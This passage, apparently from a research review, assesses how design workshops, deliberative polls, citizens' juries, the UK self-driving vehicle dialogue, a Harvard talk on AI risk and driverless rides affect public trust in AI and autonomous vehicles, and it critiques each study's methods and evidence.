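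Another weakness of imagined futures is that few people have used a driverless vehicle, so their predictions about how they would behave in one may be wrong. In *Beyond Driving*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by starting from real journeys. Their nine participants kept a travel diary for a week, recording what they did and felt before, during and after each trip. They then wrote scenes set in a driverless car and acted them out in a vehicle cabin with mixed reality, which combines computer images with real surroundings. The study was about how people would spend their time in the car, but researchers could use the same method to study trust. For example, someone whose diary describes missing the last train with a nearly flat phone could act out deciding whether to take a driverless taxi. Acting out the scene puts nobody at risk, so it still can't show what the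 person would do in the real situation.

### A "driverless" ride with a driver

In the workshops described in *User engagement*, Langley, Robinson and Waller (2023) gave people a ride in a real car. They ran the workshops at Keele University for Zero Carbon Rugeley, a project to design a local energy system for an English town. Of the 20 participants, 16 were Keele staff or students and four were Rugeley residents already heavily involved in the project.

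The Keele participants wrote down the first three words that "autonomous vehicles" brought to mind and rated their knowledge of the subject from 1 to 10. They then heard a half-hour talk from Conigital, the company demonstrating the car. Afterwards they rotated through activities in pairs, listing benefits and concerns and taking a 15-minute ride. A human drove the car throughout, while engineers explained how the sensors would work in driverless mode.

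All nine people in the first session rated their knowledge between 1 and 3 beforehand and between 4 and 6 afterwards. These self-ratings show that people felt better informed, but not whether they had understood the talk. One person in the second session gave "It is possible. Give it a chance" as their key learning, which is closer to encouragement than knowledge. Langley and colleagues didn't measure trust before and after.

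In the debriefing interviews, several people said the car was less futuristic than they had expected, and one was less worried after hearing how carefully the engineers were working. Some of those who already knew about the technology were less impressed, because they had seen the sensors but not the car driving itself. On one of the residents' rides, another car pulled out and the driver had to brake hard. A passenger wondered afterwards whether the car could have coped with "the stupidity of other people" on its own. The ride couldn't show this because a human was driving, although it was probably the most important thing to find out.

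Langley and colleagues also say that the workshops helped technical teams understand the public's views. This is plausible, since the engineers spent the day answering questions, but the researchers present no evidence from the engineers themselves. Nobody seems to have asked them what surprised them or what they would do differently.

### Disabled teenagers as researchers

*Disabled Young People as Researchers, Designers and Makers* (White, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Sheffield project that gave participants much more control. The team treated nine pupils aged 12 to 18 at a special school in South Yorkshire as fellow researchers. The pupils had a range of physical and cognitive impairments. White and colleagues argue that technologists tend to see disabled people as users of finished products, if they consider disabled people at all.

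The first three workshops were about trust. The pupils made "circles of trust" on the floor and placed people and objects in them by how much they trusted each one, as the project's *Easy read project summary* explains. They also tried out two robots. The University of Sheffield's *On building trust* records that the pupils agreed that trust involves honesty and being sure that someone will follow an instruction, and that it goes both ways. They considered dogs trustworthy, but not cats.

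The last principle could make survey scores hard to interpret. At the Trust Me? project's expert workshop, a student described software that questions a doubtful instruction before acting on it. An engineer might trust a robot more for doing this, while someone who thinks of trust as following instructions might trust it less. The two could agree about what the robot does and still give it different scores.

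In three more workshops, the pupils used cardboard, motors and simple electronics to build whatever they liked. One group made a device that lets someone who doesn't speak answer a question by clapping. Another fitted a tea tray to a small robot, found that the cups toppled whenever it stopped, and added a leg to steady it. One pupil planned a robot therapist but ended up making a set of chattering teeth called Chompy, and another built a fan because the room was stuffy. According to the team's *project reflections*, the pupils had also said in discussion that they wanted robots that could learn a dance with them or join in boxing training. A researcher who assumed that disabled people mainly want help with daily tasks would probably not have asked about dancing in a questionnaire.

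This freedom also had a drawback, because researchers can learn little about trust in autonomous systems from a fan and a set of teeth. The pupils' control was also limited. Adults had chosen the project's subject, and the pupils led the analysis less than the making. White and colleagues acknowledge that the pupils were absent from the meetings where the team discussed its findings.

The project's clearest finding about trust was that the pupils wanted to meet the people who design the technology, and they later did so at engineering laboratories in Sheffield and York. Meeting designers lets people ask questions and judge the answers. But a friendly engineer can win people's trust without making the robot any safer, so a study should check what visitors learned as well as whether they liked the engineers.

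### Icons that explain AI

Most people will never meet the designers of the software they use, so some information has to come with the product. A group at Lancaster University, several of whom also worked on The Shape of Trust, designed icons modelled on laundry labels to make AI "legible", meaning that a non-expert can tell what it is doing. *Making AI-Infused Products and Services More Legible* (Pilling, Akmal and colleagues, 2023) describes a first set of 17 icons, which showed, for example, what kind of data a system had learned from, whether it was still learning, and whether it processed data on the device or elsewhere. Lindley, Akmal and colleagues (2020) also tried the icons on signs for possible uses of AI.

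In online workshops, 47 people matched the icons to written descriptions. The icons for types of data were among the easiest to match, because they used familiar symbols such as a loudspeaker for sound and a map pin for location. The icon for an AI system that had stopped learning contained an arrow, which many people took to mean movement, so the designers replaced it. Many participants didn't know what "open data" meant. Participants were often most concerned about whether a system had learned from its users' data. There was no icon for this, so the designers added one.

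More importantly, participants noticed that the icons showed how an AI system worked but not what it was for, which many people wanted to know first. The designers added a category for the kind of decision the AI helps to make, bringing the total to 21 icons, and tested the new set on 45 people. They report a high success rate but give no percentage.

Matching icons to descriptions is an easy test. Someone guessing at random would get one icon right on average, and each icon a person recognises leaves fewer options for the rest. The designers noticed participants working out whole groups of icons by resemblance, and acknowledge that having the descriptions made the task easier. On a real product, people would see a few icons with no list of answers. A stricter test would show one icon at a time and ask what it means.

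Many participants said the workshop had taught them more about AI and data collection, and a few said they would immediately stop their devices from sharing their location, though nobody checked whether they did. If they did, better understanding had made them less willing to depend on a system, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with risk cards. But the Lancaster participants had spent the session discussing AI with the icons' designers, and the discussion may have influenced them more than the icons did.

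### How workshops go wrong

Workshops tend to attract people who already like technology. The Keele researchers recorded 14 people's reasons for coming, which included "It's the future!" and "I love cars". Nobody said they came because they were worried, although several had written "scary" or "unsafe" among their first three words. In Coventry, the average marker was on the favourable side of the line before the event began. Imagination Lancaster's *Designing Legible AI* (2020), an article on the Lancaster group's own website, asked for volunteers. Its readers were probably more interested in technology than most people. Participants in the group's earlier sessions included master's students in digital management, according to Imagination Lancaster's *Researching AI Legibility through Design* (2020). This problem is often visible in a team's description of how it recruited people, or in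 a list of their occupations.

Practitioners have tried several ways to recruit a more varied group. Langley and colleagues offered a £10 supermarket voucher to attract a wider range of people. Chen and colleagues chose nine of the 53 volunteers who completed a questionnaire, to cover a range of ages, jobs and travel habits. Raats and colleagues asked people from an earlier study to bring neighbours and friends, which can reach those who would ignore an advertisement, though friends often think alike. In Sheffield, teachers invited the pupils they thought would benefit, which may have left out pupils who were harder to involve. Any team can also ask volunteers a question from a national survey, such as whether they are more excited or concerned about AI, and report how their answers compare with the public's.

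Experts and confident speakers can dominate the discussion. If most of the quotations in a report come from a few people, that is a warning sign. Ulahannan and colleagues quote 15 of their 36 participants, a better spread than the eight out of 22 in the report on the Trust Me? expert workshop. But they encouraged the facilitators to join the conversation, and they relied on the facilitators' notes because they made no audio recording. The facilitators could therefore influence both the discussion and the record of it. The researchers say recordings would have helped, although several people talking at each table would have made them hard to analyse.

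Raats and colleagues warn that less articulate people may get less time to speak, and their facilitators deliberately encouraged everyone to take part. At Keele, each person wrote three words before the group began talking, so nobody could copy the most confident speaker. The Sheffield team and the pupils agreed on rules, including listening to each other and saying when something was difficult. When one pupil had to leave for care or medication, the rest of the group stopped work until that pupil returned. In a mixed event, members of the public could also meet alone first and bring their own list of questions to the experts.

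A prototype's peculiarities can influence people's answers. Several participants at Keele complained that computers and wires filled the boot of the car. This was a fair criticism of that research vehicle but not a reason to distrust driverless cars in general, and the engineers told one participant that chips would eventually replace the equipment. The company's talk may also have influenced participants, who heard it before they listed the benefits and concerns. The first-three-words exercise partly guarded against this by recording their impressions before the talk.

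A team can also ask someone with no stake in the product to give the introduction, or show different prototypes to different groups and compare their reactions. Researchers' opinions can influence a workshop too. Degachi and colleagues disclose that they already favoured a more nuanced view of trust, so that readers can allow for it.

Even a well-run workshop has little effect on a product if its findings never reach the developers. A typical sign of this is a report that ends with advice to designers in general and doesn't mention anyone who has agreed to follow it. The Ideas Café had a better route to developers than most workshops because one of the paper's authors worked at Jaguar Land Rover, but the researchers left the comments about the car's interface for future work and reported no change to a vehicle.

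The Sheffield team took the pupils to laboratories and presented its methods to the Sheffield Robotics Network, according to the website of Reimagining Trustworthy Autonomous Systems with Disabled Young People. Colin Paterson, a computer scientist at York, said in the University of York's *Trustworthy autonomous systems for all* (2023) that the design of these systems "isn't currently equitable or participatory". A developer who attends a talk or hosts a visit may agree with him and still change nothing. The Lancaster icons improved between workshops because the people running the tests also drew them. But those people did not make the AI products that the icons were meant to describe, so use of the icons would depend on other companies.

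The most direct remedy is to involve developers from the start and ask them to respond in writing to each request from participants, saying what they will change and why they have rejected the rest. The organisers can check six months later whether the developers have made the changes. They can also test whether the developers learned anything. At Keele, the engineers could have listed what they thought were the public's five biggest concerns, once before the first ride and again at the end of the day. Comparing both lists with what participants wrote would have taken a few minutes.

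## Public deliberation and first-hand experience as other ways to close the gap

Most of the design workshops involved no more than a few dozen people, many of whom already liked technology. Organisers of public deliberation try to recruit a cross-section of the population instead. They give people balanced information, time to argue and access to experts before asking what they think. A more direct approach is to let people ride in an autonomous vehicle, then check whether they trust it more.

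### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys people's opinions before and after a short course of study. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one about chatbots that the lab held with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in October 2023.

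1. The polling firm YouGov questioned 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they were interested in an online discussion.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would answer the questionnaires but not take part in the discussion.
3. Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked it.
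4. Over a weekend, participants talked in small groups by video. Software managed the queue to speak, nudged quiet people and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and the control group answered the questionnaire again.

Ideally, organisers start by drawing names at random. But YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up for surveys, and only 1,545 of those it questioned, about 9%, took part. Around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. YouGov weighted the results for characteristics such as age, sex and education, but this can't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots. Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to each country's general population is therefore too strong.

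| Share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants in all four countries moved towards the optimism that Pew found among experts. They also became more aware of at least one fault. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points.

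Discussion may not have caused all of the increase in optimism. The share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the two questionnaires, so some people may have changed their minds after trying one. The published comparison with the control group doesn't show how much of the increase came from discussion, because it covers only the policy proposals.

The evidence on those proposals is stronger. In Brazil, support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.15 points more among participants than in the control group, from a starting average of about 5. It also fell in Spain and the United States. Support rose in all three countries for using past conversations if people knew about it and could delete their history. Participants had become clearer about the conditions under which they would accept this use of their data,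 rather than simply more or less trusting of chatbots.

Of the 144 comparisons with the control group (36 questions in four countries), 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation evidently changed some opinions, but most comparisons showed no detectable effect.

The participants may have been keener than the control group, which would weaken these comparisons. Only 39% of the people invited attended the weekend event, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire. Before the event began, Brazilian participants already disliked the secret use of past conversations more than the control group did. The analysis also doesn't compare participants with the experts on the panels, so it can't show whether the two groups' views ended up closer together.

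### More recent polls

In November 2025, the lab held a similar forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries describe what participants preferred, but not how much their views changed. Meta was one of six companies involved, so it has an interest in how people interpret the findings. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies.

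Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 on a 7-point scale, the usual sample-size formula puts the smallest shift that could be reliably detected at about 0.4 points for the national comparison and about 0.8 for Colorado.

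The method has also been used outside Europe and the Americas. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum with around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury is smaller and takes longer. Jurors hear witnesses, question them, deliberate and give a verdict. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in the United States devised the method in 1971. In February 2019, juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the systems less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues analysed the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

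The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 18 for each jury, aiming to match the English population on age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. This produced a varied group, but not a random sample. Each juror received £500 plus £25 in expenses, which probably attracted some people who would never have volunteered to discuss AI without pay.

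*Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the jurors' programme. One witness described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one for explanations. Jurors then considered four scenarios, and in each they chose between a system that was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, one that was 85% accurate and explained them partly, and one that was 95% accurate and explained nothing.

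| Votes of the 36 jurors | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In 1,000 decisions, the most accurate system would make 50 mistakes and the least accurate 250. For decisions about strokes and kidneys, nearly all the jurors thought this difference in accuracy mattered more than an explanation. A group in Coventry said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." For decisions about jobs and criminal justice, more jurors wanted an explanation, which could help people improve their prospects and help others notice a biased system.

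van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may value explanations in healthcare less than professionals often assume. That is a useful warning to designers who expect explanations to earn trust everywhere, but the study measured only the jurors. The ICO did take the findings to three roundtables of data scientists, executives, lawyers and other practitioners. They discussed their reactions and whether the jurors' expectations were feasible, but did not vote on the four scenarios. A vote would have taken a few minutes and produced a small matched comparison.

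The verdicts also depend on the choice the organisers offered jurors. Some experts think the trade-off between accuracy and explanation is artificial. The ICO acknowledged this, but kept the trade-off because it forced jurors to reveal their priorities. Jurors who gave up an explanation to avoid 200 mistakes in 1,000 might not do the same to avoid only five.

A single jury can also give a misleading impression. Both juries saw the same materials and heard the same presentations, but on job applications, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while the jurors in Manchester split evenly between the three systems.

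Surveys can measure this kind of preference more cheaply. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation for five uses of AI. Juries are better at revealing people's reasons and giving them time to learn what the question involves. But jurors' opinions gradually become less typical of the public's. The Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Coventry juror who felt "like quite an expert" by the end.

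### The UK dialogue on self-driving vehicles

The largest UK exercise on driverless vehicles took place between October and December 2018. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports on its 15 workshops for the Department for Transport, three each in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes. ("CAV" stands for connected and automated vehicle.) Recruiters described the subject only as "the future of transport" to avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts. In total, 158 people attended at least two sessions.

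At the first workshop, held in an evening, participants gave their initial views. At the second, which lasted a full day, they questioned specialists and compared three imagined futures with the present. At the third, they wrote principles for introducing the vehicles. They voted on the same questions at the end of each workshop.

| Number who expected a positive impact | On society | On themselves and their families |
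|---|---|---|
| Before the workshops | 127 of 154 | 124 of 154 |
| End of workshop 1 | 99 of 154 | 85 of 153 |
| End of workshop 2 | 98 of 148 | 96 of 147 |
| End of workshop 3 | 109 of 150 | 93 of 150 |

Whether participants became more or less optimistic depends on the starting point. The share who expected a positive impact on society fell from 82% at recruitment to 64% after the first evening, then rose to 73% by the last workshop. The initial answers may have been quick reactions to a recruiter's questionnaire, or the first evening may have made people think of problems they had never considered. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell what caused the drop. McCool treats the votes as indicative only.

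The discussions show more clearly where specialists persuaded people. Many participants worried about who would be responsible after a crash and were reassured to hear about existing law and work on insurance. They were much less willing to accept that a vehicle only has to be safer than human drivers on average. Most wanted to understand the new risks it would introduce, such as hacking or network failure. The answer to one question often raised another. For example, when a specialist described central traffic control, people worried about what would happen if it broke down.

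By the end, participants had set six conditions for feeling comfortable with the vehicles:

- They must be proven safe and secure.
- Everyone must have access to the benefits.
- They must be good for society and jobs.
- People must keep control of their transport choices.
- There must be clear rules on accountability.
- New bodies should oversee the technology.

Several of these concern government and industry rather than the car, so better engineering alone could not satisfy them. *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles A Multi-Method Study*, a more recent working paper from the UK Energy Research Centre, similarly found that people's priorities differ from those of policymakers and developers. Stilgoe and Cohen, who helped run the 2018 dialogue, drew on such work to argue against treating public acceptance as the goal.

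### What the specialists and officials learned

The UK dialogue has better evidence than most about its effect on experts. The Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), an independent evaluation by the consultancy 3KQ, asked specialists, officials and observers what they had taken from it. Some mentioned new concerns about antisocial behaviour, personal space and how the roads would work while human drivers still used them. Others said it had mostly confirmed what they already thought. The government's vehicle policy unit used the findings to change the wording of its draft strategy and its plans for communicating with the public, but the evaluators expected no substantive change to its goals.

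These are people's own accounts of what they learned, and some of the lessons may be wrong. Several said the dialogue had challenged the assumption that older people would find the technology harder to trust. McCool found few differences by age, but warns that the sample was too small to show that no differences exist.

The evaluators also describe how facilitators limited the experts' influence by stepping in if observers or officials began correcting participants or trying to change their views. The third workshops had the opposite problem of too few experts. The budget covered only two specialists for three tables, so one table at a time had nobody to question.

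### An evening at Harvard

A public talk is far cheaper than either kind of deliberation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at one in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

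About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. This measures belief about a risk rather than trust. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

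| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates were not clearly related to how much they had heard. Afterwards, those who had heard less gave higher estimates, so the event appears to have opened a gap between newcomers and self-described experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. That is possible, but only two people lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

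"Expert" also has an unusual meaning here, based on familiarity with arguments that AI threatens humanity. A retired teacher who had read widely might count as an expert, but an engineer who had never read those arguments would not. The survey asked about this familiarity only after the event, when people persuaded by the talk might have felt that they had known little before.

Newcomers' estimates moved towards that of Soares, an expert on these arguments, but away from those of most AI researchers. Researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. Anyone who says that an event moved the public "towards experts" therefore has to specify which experts. It is also impossible to say whether the newcomers' new estimates were better calibrated, because there is no independent measurement of the risk.

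The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was already in the 40–60% range. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift, which shows that the changes were lopsided but doesn't explain why. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, so an independent team should repeat it, randomly assigning people to attend now or later.

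### Does riding in a driverless vehicle build trust?

In the American poll that Bishop reported, people who had ridden in a driverless car were far more comfortable with the idea than people who hadn't (40% against 5%). Some of the riders were probably comfortable before they rode, which could explain part of the difference.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 residents are keen to try a driverless taxi, and 70 of them (35%) are already comfortable with it. Of the other 800, 40 (5%) are comfortable. Only the 200 keen residents take a ride, and afterwards 80 of them (40%) are comfortable. A survey would then find the same 35-point difference between riders and non-riders as the American poll, although riding had raised comfort among the riders by only 5 points.

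Questioning the same riders before and after removes most of this bias, but not the effect of news or of answering twice. A stronger design offers free rides to a randomly chosen half of a sample. The researchers then compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't, including those who turned it down:

effect of riding = difference between the halves ÷ share of the offered half who rode

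If 60% of people offered a ride accept, and average trust is 0.3 points higher in the offered half than in the other half, then riding raised trust by an average of 0.5 points (0.3 ÷ 0.6) among those who accepted. This assumes that the offer itself had no effect and that nobody in the other half took a ride. The same calculation would suit a deliberative poll with low turnout, but Stanford sent its second questionnaire only to invitees who attended.

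The UK dialogue avoided much of the self-selection problem because recruiters did not mention a ride. Everyone at the second workshop in Milton Keynes travelled in a self-driving pod on a test track, and all but one person at Millbrook rode in a highly automated car with a safety driver. In Leeds, nine people used a simulator. According to McCool, the organisers gave no rides in Glasgow or Abergavenny, partly because of the distance to the test sites, and this let them compare people with and without the experience.

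The rides did not significantly change participants' views on the main themes, but they made people think about practical details, such as where to put shopping or a pram. The pods travelled at ten miles an hour, and some participants came away thinking that full automation was further off than they had supposed. People quickly felt comfortable on board, but pointed out that they had already spent hours discussing the vehicles and that someone who hadn't might not feel comfortable so quickly.

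This result is weak evidence that rides have no effect. It comes from the organisers' reading of the discussions, and the published votes combine all five places. Only 68 people had any of the three experiences, so even a careful comparison with the roughly 90 others could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more on a 7-point scale. The vehicles were 2018 prototypes, so the result may not apply well to a working driverless taxi on a city street.

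Even if a ride raises a passenger's trust, that trust may not match the car's actual safety any better than before. Suppose a car fails dangerously once in 10,000 journeys. The other 9,999 passengers will have an uneventful trip, and many will feel reassured, but they would have had the same experience in a car that was ten times safer. A ride is better evidence about things that happen on every journey, such as whether the car brakes smoothly or stops somewhere convenient.

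### Crashes and other incidents

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and participants in the UK dialogue still brought it up early in workshops that began more than six months later. The dialogue could not measure how much the crash had changed their trust, because nobody had questioned them before it happened.

The dialogue's organisers knew that another crash could affect their results. UK SBS's *CAV Public Acceptability (Dialogue)*, the government's invitation to tender, warned in April 2018 of "a real risk of one or more high profile incidents" during the project. The team asked participants to note any mention of the vehicles between workshops, and found no major coverage that was likely to have influenced them. A control group would have protected the results better, since a mid-project crash would have affected both groups.

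Both a crash and the company's response to it can damage trust. In the experiment by McGrath and colleagues, descriptions of poor performance and of poor integrity lowered trust in a self-driving car by similar amounts, but reading a description is very different from seeing a death on the news. The Cumbrian farmers' long memory of the Sellafield fire suggests that a cover-up may damage trust for longer than the accident itself.

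A crash doesn't always justify a loss of trust in the driving. Suppose a fleet covers 10 million miles a month and independent testers expect one serious crash per 10 million miles. If they are right, about 63% of months would have at least one serious crash, so a single crash would be little reason to trust the cars less. Only 8% of months would have three or more, so that many would be a good reason to doubt the testers' figure. If the company withheld its video of even one crash, people could reasonably trust the company much less while trusting its cars as much as before.

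A study of how incidents affect trust should survey the same people at regular intervals, so that it has their answers from before an incident as well as after. Comparing people who have heard about a crash with people who haven't is less reliable, because those who follow such news may already have been more worried.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | People taking part | Main or known costs | Evidence of change | Experts |
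|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's deliberative poll, 2023 | 1,545 | Polling firm, online platform, expert panels | Before and after, with a control group for the proposals | Answered questions; not compared with participants |
| Citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 | £18,900 in payments to jurors, plus staff and venues | Votes after hearing evidence | Discussed the findings; no matched vote |
| UK vehicle dialogue, 2018 | 158 | Contract worth up to £264,000 before tax | Repeated votes, no control group | Described what they had learned |
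| Rides within the UK dialogue | 68 | Vehicles, safety staff and test sites | Organisers' reading of the discussions | Not compared with riders |
| Harvard event, 2026 | 89 of about 180 | One evening and an online poll | Before and after, no control group | Ten self-described experts |
| Design workshops with the public | 9 to 47 in most studies | Facilitators, materials and prototypes | Mainly comments and designs | Rarely measured separately |
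| The Shape of Trust | No published count | Building and staffing an exhibit | None published | Consulted beforehand, not measured afterwards |

The UK dialogue could have cost up to about £1,670 per participant, a figure that also covers design, analysis and reporting. A design workshop is usually much cheaper and can uncover concerns the organisers had not thought of, such as sharing a small pod with a drunk stranger. Participants in a deliberative poll mostly respond to proposals written by others. A team could therefore start with a few design workshops and put the concerns they raise into a deliberative poll.

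None of these events can directly change the views of a whole country. Even Meta's poll included only 1,545 people across four countries, and only they received the briefing and joined the discussion. Deliberation can have a wider effect if it leads a company or regulator to change something that other people notice. Rides could reach millions of people as driverless taxis spread, but the evidence about their effect on trust is among the weakest for any of these methods.

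Surveying the experts too would add very little to the cost of these events. The witnesses, specialists and engineers already attend, so the organisers could give them the public's questionnaire before and after the event and ask them to guess the public's average answers. Five expert witnesses at a jury would be far too few to represent a profession, but their answers would show whether any of them had changed their minds after listening to the jurors.
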